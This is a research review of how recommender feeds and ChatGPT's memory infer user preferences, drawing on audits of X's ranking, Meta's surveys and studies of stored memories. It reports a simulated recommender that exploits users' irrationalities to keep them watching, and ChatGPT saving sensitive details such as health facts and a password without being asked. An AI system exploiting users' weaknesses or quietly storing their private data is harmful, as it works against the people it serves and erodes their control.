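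The method fails if both effects fade at the same rate, and the model does not cover long-term addiction. The method also needs a lot of data. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike.

For an assistant, return visits would be harder to interpret. The grant writer might come back the next morning because the comments helped, or because they were wrong and she has to ask again. If she wins the grant, she might not return for months.

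### When a system learns a user's weaknesses

To separate what a user values from what tempts her, a system must learn what tempts her, and a company could use that knowledge to hold her attention. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated this with a system that recommends one video a day from 1,000. Each user has five preferences, such as for certain genres, and five irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. She watches a video to the end with probability e^(−D−I), where D is the squared distance between the video and her preferences, and I is the squared distance between the video's tricks and her weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100D to her, and doing something else is worth 0.

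For example, a video with D = 0.05 and I = 0.60 would be worth 5 to the user, and she would have a 52% chance of finishing it. One with D = 0.15 and I = 0.10 would be worth −5, but she would have a 78% chance of finishing it. A system designed to maximize her chance of finishing a video will recommend the second.

In the simulation, users finished 77% of the videos picked by a system with this goal and full knowledge of the users, but the average value of the videos to them was about −2.4. When a system always picked the video closest to their preferences, users finished only 46%, but the average value was about +3.

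Gorman and Armstrong also tested systems that started with partial information about users and learned the rest from what they watched. The one given only users' preferences did the least harm at first. As it learned their weaknesses, its recommendations got worse for them and approached those of the fully informed system. Accurate answers to a sign-up questionnaire would likewise protect users only temporarily if the system's goal is still to keep them watching.

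The researchers conclude that AI systems should learn people's values directly, because learning their biases first and then inferring their values is more dangerous. They also cite a proof that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationalities, since different combinations of the two can produce the same choices, so a designer has to assume something about how people go wrong. Agarwal and colleagues assume that impulses fade faster, and Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings are more considered than choices. The simulation is stronger evidence about goals than about knowledge, because a system that aimed to satisfy users' preferences would have no reason to exploit their weaknesses.

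### Field tests since 2025

Recent field tests have mostly changed how people tell a feed what they want. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts with 15 people over ten days. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension asks about particular videos as they scroll. It adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm. A comparison group could also state preferences and adjust the feed, but had to start the process themselves.

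Videos that users wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% in the comparison group. Compass users revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times, compared with 0.14 times in the comparison group, where people often forgot their system was there. Both groups found their systems about equally easy to use. The test is small, and it supports reminders and automatic adjustment more than any particular way of learning preferences.

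Asking people about more of their preferences doesn't guarantee a better feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an interview helped people add requirements they had left out when describing a feed themselves. They approved the longer descriptions but did not prefer the resulting feeds. Some complained that the interview feed emphasised the wrong things, and the researchers have since added a step where users rank their priorities. Khambatta and colleagues' model avoids this problem because it predicts one overall rating for each article.

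Other tests change the ranking itself. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), feeds ranked by values users had selected were unrelated to the platform's engagement ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter's ranking against what users said about the posts. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes a trial of alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and Twitter that found modest benefits. Engagement rose on Twitter but not on Facebook or Reddit, and the researchers do not know why.

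None of these tests repeats the comparison between actual and ideal preferences over weeks of ordinary use. Such a test would have to avoid distorting what the recommender learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a temporary campaign for a social good made a platform more engaging, because the algorithm learned from how users responded, and the effect lasted after the campaign ended. A prompt that asks people to reflect on their feed also produces clicks, and an algorithm trained on engagement may respond to those clicks by showing more of whatever was on the screen.

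## The ranked feed on Twitter and X compared with what users say they value

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, gives its users two feeds. One shows recent posts from the accounts they have chosen to follow, newest first. The other is ranked by an algorithm that learns from behaviour. It estimates how likely the user is to like, repost, reply to or linger over each post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Two research teams have compared both feeds with what users say they value, using data from 2023 and 2024.

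### What users said about each post

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension. It recorded the first ten posts the ranked feed would have shown each user, while the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each user followed. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each post, they reported what emotions it expressed, what emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. If a post was political, they also answered questions about its slant and its hostility to the other side.

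The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological timeline. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political posts | +0.37 |
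| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

The ranked feed made readers feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because platforms tend to keep the algorithms that bring users back.

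Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, so the audit does not show that the algorithm generally picked posts people didn't want. But users wanted the ranked feed's political posts less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also had to judge every post, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. They may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy political fights, as some readers in the news experiment may have been about liking gossip.

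### A timeline ranked by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to simulate a different feed. They scored each of the roughly 20 posts a user had judged, giving it 1 point if the user wanted posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These posts were happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those in the ranked feed.

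But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those with the ranked feed.

Whether this is a drawback depends on what the feed is for. A user may want to hear less from her political opponents even after thinking it over, and the harm may be mainly to public debate. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference, not just a reflex that people would correct on reflection.

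A small change to how the simulation broke ties avoided much of the problem. Posts could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the original version ordered tied posts at random. When the researchers instead ranked the tied posts that were less hostile to the out-group higher, hostile content fell sharply without any increase in posts from the reader's own side. A larger pool might also help, because the algorithm had picked about half of the 20 posts for their predicted engagement, which may have left few civil posts from opponents to choose from.

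Users can also state general values instead of judging posts one at a time. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, people set weights on values such as caring and tradition, and the system re-ranked their own X feeds to match. The new order was almost unrelated to X's. In blind tests, people could tell which feed reflected their values, though this got harder as they adjusted more values at once. Their ability to recognise the feed doesn't show that they would rather use it.

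### What people follow and what the algorithm promotes

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked more broadly whether the algorithm promotes the values its users hold. In September and October 2024, they collected both feeds from 715 American users of X, chosen to be nationally representative. Participants reported their priorities among 19 basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that the algorithm would promote a post from an account the user followed.

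Researchers compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with two other rankings, using a correlation that runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical order). The correlation was +0.30 with how often the values appeared in posts from accounts the person followed, and −0.15 with how strongly the algorithm amplified each value. The algorithm gave the biggest boost to posts about tradition, conforming to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for nature. Someone who ranks caring first and tradition last would therefore have a negative correlation with what the algorithm amplified.

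The negative figure describes the change that ranking makes, so a feed that starts with posts from well-chosen accounts can still reflect a user's values after the algorithm has moved it slightly away from them. The estimate also leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which the For You feed mixes in. Because the researchers estimated amplification with a model fitted across users, the result shows that the algorithm's general tendencies conflicted with typical users' values, but it is weaker evidence about how the algorithm treated any one person.

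Following an account is an explicit choice that lasts until the user reverses it, and in this respect it is more like a setting than a click. A user who follows a nature photographer is asking for future posts without having to describe her values. Over the years she may make hundreds of these choices, each with some experience of the account. This may be why the accounts people followed matched their stated values better than the ranking did.

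However, Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their timelines, so the ranked feed gradually influences the chronological one as well. People can also keep following accounts that no longer interest them.

### Replying to what one opposes

After collecting users' feeds, Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what those users did over the next 24 hours. The table gives the average correlation between users' stated values and either the values in each set of posts or the values the algorithm amplified.

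| Compared with stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Amplification by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Amplification, replication study | −0.20 | 0.04 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values about as well as the accounts they followed, and Democrats' reposts matched better. So behaviour in general was not a bad guide to stated values. Replies were, probably because people often reply to a post in order to argue with it. (Reposts may match so well partly because other people see them, and users choose what they want to be associated with.)

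Replies also count heavily in the ranking. A typical feed algorithm multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds the results. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. As an invented example, suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. She has a 2% chance of liking a politician's provocative post and a 1.5% chance of replying. If a like counts 1 and a reply 27, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 and the provocative post scores 0.02 + 0.405 = 0.425. The provocative post ranks higher in her feed, although she is five times as likely to like the photo.

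If she then argues with the politician, the algorithm has more evidence that she replies to such posts, so it shows her more of them. Epstein and colleagues propose that this loop affects Democrats more because X contains more content that conflicts with their values. They found that the posts with the most engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

The evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers had 961 value-labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagements were replies, which would be about 65. The popularity of posts that appeal to Republicans could also produce a party difference, even if Democrats' own replies had no effect. Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test the mechanism causally, with enough data. X could do this by lowering the weight on replies for a random group of users and checking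 whether their feeds moved closer to their values.

Their replication again found a clear gap between the parties, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive instead of slightly negative. The evidence that the algorithm amplified values at odds with users' own is therefore stronger for Democrats than for users overall. Users did not fully notice the mismatch. On average, Democrats and Republicans both thought the amplified values were somewhat aligned with their own, and Republicans saw closer alignment than Democrats did.

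X has changed its ranking since both audits collected their main data. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) describes a new model that scores posts entirely from the user's past interactions. Hutchinson's *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (2026) reports that in July 2026 X began giving priority to posts from mutuals, people who follow each other. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives one user's reading of the latest public code. In that reading, a predicted reply between mutuals is worth 20 points and a like 0.708, so the ratio is still about 28 to 1. X has also added a label for posts that fish for replies. Predicted replies to these posts are not supposed to count, but Mick could not confirm that this rule is active.

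An assistant could misread an argument in the same way. If the grant writer spends six messages disputing a comment on her budget, an assistant that treats long exchanges as a sign of interest will learn to give her more comments like it.

### Behaviour as a message to the algorithm

The user who argues with the politician doesn't intend to ask for more of the same. Other users choose their actions to influence what the algorithm learns. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. Their analysis covered 657 people, who each listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. A third group got no such information.

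People's actions did not affect the choice of songs. Yet the group told about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the group told about listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who expected none, and moved through the songs faster. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information.

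Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the group told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than the group told nothing, although its instructions never mentioned likes or dislikes. Information about the algorithm also had about the same effect on people who expected no recommendations, which is harder to explain because they had nothing to gain in the study from training it. They may have been acting out of habit, as the researchers suggest, or trying to be helpful.

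In a survey afterwards, about 47% clearly described training or misleading the algorithms they use in daily life. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions and the results varied widely. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated to get more punk. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid getting too many similar ones, or used private browsing to keep a passing curiosity out of their profile.

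In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people would see. Activists, for instance, like and comment on posts they believe the algorithm is suppressing.

A like can therefore mean "I enjoyed this", "show me more of this genre" or "other people should see this". Cen and colleagues point out that this can mislead a platform testing a new algorithm, because users may click "like" more often to correct recommendations that have got worse. The thermostat owner who rationed his adjustments also used them to communicate with a machine, but he could at least open the schedule and see what the thermostat had learned.

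### Why platforms rank by engagement, and what they add

Companies have evidence that ranking by engagement keeps people on their platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, including Milli, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people from industry and research, with seven major platforms represented. Several platforms keep some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and these users spend less time on the platform and are less likely to return. In experiments in 2020, switching people to such a feed cut their time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months.

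Chronological feeds may not match what users say they value any better. In the same experiments, switching users to a chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because it removed some of the quality filtering built into the ranked feeds.

A short test of how these filters affect engagement can mislead a company about its own interests. When Facebook removed some of them, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. Similarly, when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was rising after three months.

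Platforms could let users correct the ranking themselves, but apart from following accounts, at most a few percent use the controls for doing so. The default setting also makes a large difference. According to Meta's internal documents, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to choose to, while 35% left it hidden when that was the default.

Platforms can also ask a small random sample of users about particular posts and train a model to predict everyone else's answers, much as the news researchers did with ideal preferences. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already did this. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute, in a commentary on recommender design, calls the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive". Platforms that send people to a workshop may be unusually interested in its subject, and a platform can run surveys while giving the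 answers little weight.

The predictions are also weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Milli and colleagues' simulated timeline used each person's real answers, so it shows what a platform could do if it predicted those answers perfectly.

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When asked whether a post is "worth your time", users tend to choose one of the top two ratings out of five, so the question doesn't separate good posts from excellent ones. A company can also choose an innocuous question because the answers will justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation.

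### Surveys and return visits

At the workshop, several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this in 2024, but Meta has since published some.

Meta asks a random sample of Facebook Reels viewers how well a video matches their interests. Its paper *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when Meta's earlier rules inferred from behaviour that a video was a true interest, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than ten million users, adding the model to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.84% and raised engagement by 5.2%. Retention also improved, though Meta gives no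 figure. Some of the gain in ratings is to be expected, since the model was built to predict answers to the same question.

In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions on a video feed in 18 countries. They asked separate groups whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Predictions of who would come back the next day were correct 78% of the time using behavioural and demographic data alone. Adding the question about returning raised this to 83%, while neither of the other two questions made a significant difference.

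When Meta adjusted the ranking for two weeks using predictions of how users would answer a question about returning, visits per user rose by only 0.03%, though even that may be worth having for a company of its size. Users also got a slightly less annoying feed, with "not interested" clicks down by 2.6% and reported content down by 1.4%.

But people answer the question about returning by forecasting their behaviour, so someone who can't stop watching gossip videos might truthfully answer "very likely" while wishing she could stop. Her answer to "Was this video worth your time?" would be closer to what she wants on reflection. A company that chose between the two questions by how well they predicted return visits would keep the one about returning.

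## ChatGPT's memory: from requested notes to an inferred profile

Feeds learn mostly from clicks and viewing time, but people tell ChatGPT about themselves in words. They mention in passing that they are vegetarian, have a deadline on Friday or can't stand bullet points. In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a box where they could write such things down. By 2026 ChatGPT was writing a profile of them from their conversations.

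### Four mechanisms in three years

| Mechanism | What it stores | Who starts it | How it goes out of date | How a user corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions (July 2023) | Text the user writes | The user | The user's needs change and the text doesn't | Edit the text |
| Saved memories (April 2024) | A list of short notes | The user or ChatGPT | Old notes stay on the list | Delete a note, or tell ChatGPT to forget it |
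| Reference to past chats (April 2025) | Insights from earlier conversations | ChatGPT | Old interests linger | Tell ChatGPT, delete the chat or turn the feature off |
| Profile written by "dreaming" (June 2026) | A prose summary arranged by topic | ChatGPT | The background process misses or misreads a change | Edit the summary, and delete the sources behind it |

Custom instructions are an explicit setting. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023) gives the example of a teacher who writes once that they teach third-grade science, which ChatGPT then considers in every reply. The teacher has to know what to write and remember to change it when they move to another grade. OpenAI warned that during the test period ChatGPT might overlook an instruction or apply it where the user did not intend.

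Saved memories let ChatGPT write some of the notes about a user, and from the start these included notes the user hadn't requested. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which announced the first tests, said users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". In one of its examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for her birthday card. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of the 2026 system, describes saved memories as notes that depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the feature saved only what users explicitly asked for, which contradicts the 2024 announcement.

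Users could at least see these notes, and from September 2024 ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice with a link to the whole list. But the notes could go out of date, because each one stayed the same until someone or something changed it, and a note about travelling to Singapore in July was still there in August.

In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on past chats as well as the list. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the aim as "ai systems that get to know you over your life". The feature went first to paying users outside the UK and the European Economic Area. It was on by default except for people who had already turned memory off.

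### What one user found in his profile

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes noticing the change when he asked ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. ChatGPT explained that he had mentioned the place before.

Willison then used a prompt that made ChatGPT print its summary of him. It described his programming interests in detail, his habit of checking figures against other sources, and his "particular fondness for pelicans". Many entries concerned conversations from June to October 2024, though he read them in May 2025. The summary also classed 30 of his last 121 messages as good interactions and nine as bad.

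Willison thought ChatGPT had made fairly good choices in editing his history, but he objected to losing control over how it was used. With the earlier list, he could read each note and delete the unhelpful ones. Now a silly conversation about pelicans might affect a serious request, and he couldn't see when it did. A user may accept most of a profile but not want the assistant to use it everywhere. Willison asked for memory that stayed within a single project, and OpenAI added such an option that August.

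### A profile that rewrites itself

"Dreaming" is OpenAI's name for a background process that reads across many conversations and updates what ChatGPT remembers. The 2025 feature relied on a first version of it, alongside the saved list. The 2026 version doesn't need the list. It can also revise a memory as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. OpenAI cut the computing needed to offer the process to free users to about a fifth of what it had been, which made a wider release practical.

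Dreaming also picks up preferences that users don't state as preferences. For example, if a user mentions living near San Francisco, ChatGPT should suggest local options. A memory summary page shows the resulting profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can correct or add to the profile there, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up.

The grant writer's request for gentler comments after a rejection might stay on the list of saved notes for years. A process that rereads her later chats could drop the request, but she may not know whether it has.

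### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI compared the three generations of memory on three kinds of test. The figures in the table come from The Decoder, except the 2025 figure for preferences, which comes from Aesop Academy (2026).

| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

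In the recall test, the user might ask what to buy for "my photography setup", and ChatGPT passes if it uses the right details about the user's camera. In the preference test, a vegetarian asks for meal ideas without mentioning meat, and ChatGPT should suggest vegetarian ones. In the currency test, the right answer depends on how much time has passed, as when the user asks for a takeaway after flying home.

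These are large improvements in using what people have said, but none of the tests measures whether users endorse the profile. If the grant writer's profile listed a preference for encouragement, encouraging comments would count as a success on the preference test, even if they had turned into flattery.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 80 regular ChatGPT users requested copies of their own data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to the study. Sixty-five of the accounts contained saved memories, 2,050 in total. ChatGPT saved 96% of these memories without a detected request from the user.

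The researchers detected requests by searching the message that triggered each memory for wording such as "remember", "note that", "save", "add to memory" or "forget", which they found in 84 cases. This method can miss a request like "from now on, call me Sam", and it can wrongly count "how do I save this file?" as one. Neither error is likely to overturn the result. But the 96% includes notes that users would gladly have approved. Someone who mentions being vegetarian while asking for a recipe may be pleased not to have to repeat it.

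GPT-4o then labelled the contents. It classed 28% of memories as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names and details of work, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health. These shares are approximate, because on a sample of 100 memories its labels matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time on average. Because each person has many memories, more than half of the participants had at least one in a protected category, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI had said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked it to.

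The audit also reports psychological content in 52% of memories, though most of it is less intimate than that label suggests. The researchers used a scheme from psychology that counts preferences, wishes and goals as "desires", which are largely what a memory feature is meant to store, and 73% of the psychological memories contained one. Emotions, such as loneliness, appeared in 14% of the psychological memories, or about 7% of all memories.

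### Whether the notes were accurate

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said. The figure is actually the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history. That history included earlier memories, so a memory could count as grounded partly because it repeated a previous one. When they compared each memory only with the message that had triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

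Shared words between a saved memory and the user's message are also weak evidence that the memory is accurate. If a user writes "I don't like blunt comments before a deadline" and ChatGPT saves "User likes blunt comments before a deadline", nearly all the words match but the meaning is reversed.

In a second, more informative check, GPT-4o read each memory beside the user's history and judged how well the history supported it. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably true, though people also request such lists for friends.

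The audit covers the saved notes, not the profile that dreaming produces by combining many conversations. Such a profile may contain more inferences that no single message supports, though the process also has more evidence to correct bad ones.

### A larger and more varied sample

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella repeated the exercise with 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. GPT-5 labelled the memories. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them, compared with 4% in the smaller audit. The two figures are hard to compare because a memory such as "User prefers concise answers" looks the same whether or not the user requested it. Still, both samples support the conclusion that ChatGPT saved most memories without being asked.

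About 65% of these memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style, but 84 memories from 46 users recorded highly sensitive details, such as an addiction, a mental-health crisis or financial distress. ChatGPT had also saved a student's database password from their homework and several lists of drugs with their doses.

More than a quarter of the users had memories that identified someone else, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. Those people can't correct or delete what ChatGPT holds about them, and most will never know about it. Notes that are harmless separately, such as an employer, a job title and a spouse's first name, may also be enough to find a person when they appear on the same list. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that still needs manual checking, so the results may change, especially for the rarer categories.

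Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*, and most were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT had remembered. They wanted memories to be easier to see and control, but they also thought that being remembered could help build a relationship. These interviews come closer to capturing users' considered judgement than any of OpenAI's scores. The study suggests that many users had not knowingly agreed to the notes, but it doesn't show how many notes they would delete.

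### What the summary leaves out

The memory summary is the main place where a user can check the new profile, but by design it covers only part of what ChatGPT can use. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary gives a high-level view and may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. A "Sources" list may also appear below a reply, showing chats, files or emails that helped to personalise it, but this list may not include every factor either.

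The page's "Don't mention this again" control makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to something, but leaves the original chat, file or email in place. This suits a user who is tired of hearing about an old holiday, but works less well for the grant writer if she wants ChatGPT to forget her rejected application. OpenAI promises only fewer references, so ChatGPT might stop mentioning the rejection and still soften its comments because of it.

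To remove the information under OpenAI's instructions, she would have to take several steps:

1. Delete it from the memory summary and from her saved memories.
2. Delete the chat in which she first mentioned it, and any other chat that contains it, including archived ones.
3. Delete any file in her ChatGPT library that mentions it.
4. Disconnect any linked app, such as Gmail, that contains it.

A saved memory can survive after she deletes the chat it came from, and deleting only the memory leaves the chat in place. Another control, "Delete and turn off memory", clears the information in the summary but keeps her past chats, so ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns the feature on again. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Following the full procedure may also mean losing advice she wants to keep from the chat about the rejection.

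Correcting a mistake takes less work. She can highlight a sentence in the summary and type a correction, or tell ChatGPT in conversation. But OpenAI's help page gives no assurance that ChatGPT will keep the correction as it learns more about her. Google does give that assurance for manual edits on its older thermostats.

Users can also limit what goes into the profile. Temporary chats do not create or update memories unless the user saves them, and project-only memory keeps one subject separate from the rest. Where OpenAI offers the choice, people can return to the older list of saved memories, which is easier to inspect but doesn't update itself. OpenAI leaves the improved memory off in its healthcare version and in one version for regulated businesses until an administrator makes it available.

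Dash and colleagues tested a tool that intervenes even earlier, by rewording a request before the user sends it. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. In their tests, more than 94% of the reworded requests no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. The disadvantage is that the assistant can't adapt to personal facts the tool has removed.

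### Consent and visibility in Claude and Gemini

Google and Anthropic chose different defaults when they gave their assistants access to past chats in August 2025. Google turned the feature on in Gemini unless users opted out, while Claude searched earlier chats only when a user asked. Claude has since gained a memory that carries information between conversations, so the defaults at launch don't reliably show what a new user will find today. An article on the website Glasp notes that Anthropic has its own feature called dreaming, which writes its conclusions to files that people can read and audit, whereas ChatGPT users see theirs through a summary. But Anthropic's feature appears to be for AI agents that do work for companies, so the comparison may not apply to the memory that ordinary Claude users have.

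### Remembering a preference without acting on it

An accurate profile helps only if the assistant uses it when it matters. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested this separately from recall in *Know It, Act on It*. They placed 1,000 preferences from 50 invented users in long conversation histories. In one test, they asked directly about a preference, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the other, they described a situation where the same preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic for someone with a pollen allergy. A model then judged whether the reply took the allergy into account better than a reply written without memory.

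The study covered 16 systems. Some were plain language models that received the whole history, and others used separate memory software. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. Most systems did worst with preferences about health and therapy, where a failure could do the most harm.

The results depended heavily on how users had expressed a preference. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash, which had the best recall. The last column is the product of the first two, which is the share of preferences that survived both steps.

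| How the user expressed the preference | Recalled | Acted on, if recalled | Recalled and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 99.5% | 71.9% | 72% |
| Mentioned it in passing during another task | 56.1% | 47.1% | 26% |
| Implied it through related behaviour | 80.9% | 52.2% | 42% |

This is an argument for getting users to state important preferences outright, at setup or later, and for software that turns passing remarks into plain statements. When given the raw history, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, acted on 16.3% of the preferences it recalled. With Mem0, a program that extracts short facts from conversations, it acted on 54.6%. Dreaming may help ChatGPT in a similar way, although the study did not test ChatGPT's memory.

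In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used another set of invented users and also found that models followed preferences less well when users hinted at them than when users stated them directly. Models also did worse as the history grew longer and as more unrelated conversation separated the preference from the request. With histories of moderate length, a one-sentence reminder to review the user's preferences helped GPT-5 about as much as more elaborate methods.

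### Applying a preference where it does not belong

Reminding a model to use what it knows about a user could make it apply preferences more often where they don't fit. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help her sleep. A memory system retrieves the preference because it and the request are both about sound, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

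The researchers gave people and models a request together with one remembered preference, and asked whether the preference should decide the answer, support it or play no part. When it should have played no part, people recognised this 86% of the time. The models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though they were instructed to judge whether each memory applied. GPT-5 did so 12% of the time. When the researchers supplied three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people ignored all of them in 75% of cases and GPT-5 in none.

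They suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring memories because they attend more closely to everything in their context. The evidence is mixed, since the smallest of the four models had the lowest score. Newer models may do better. The Half Moon Bay sign in Willison's picture shows that the error also occurred with a real user.

Their remedy is to have the model consider how the user would have worded the request if she had wanted the preference to apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the music lover's profile alone suggests a 70% chance that she wants something rhythmic and a 30% chance that she wants something calm. Suppose also that she would have a 5% chance of asking for help sleeping if she wanted rhythmic music, and a 60% chance if she wanted calm music. Once she asks for help sleeping, the chance that she wants rhythmic music is 0.7 × 0.05 divided by (0.7 × 0.05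 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 16%, so the assistant should set the preference aside. A method along these lines corrected nearly 80% of a set of bad replies from a large commercial assistant.

The grant writer would run into this problem if ChatGPT learned that she likes blunt criticism and then bluntly criticised a letter of condolence she had drafted. OpenAI's published description of its tests includes no case like this, where a preference is accurate and current but irrelevant to the request. A system could therefore score better on following preferences while applying them more often where users don't want them.

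## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 and the tone settings that followed

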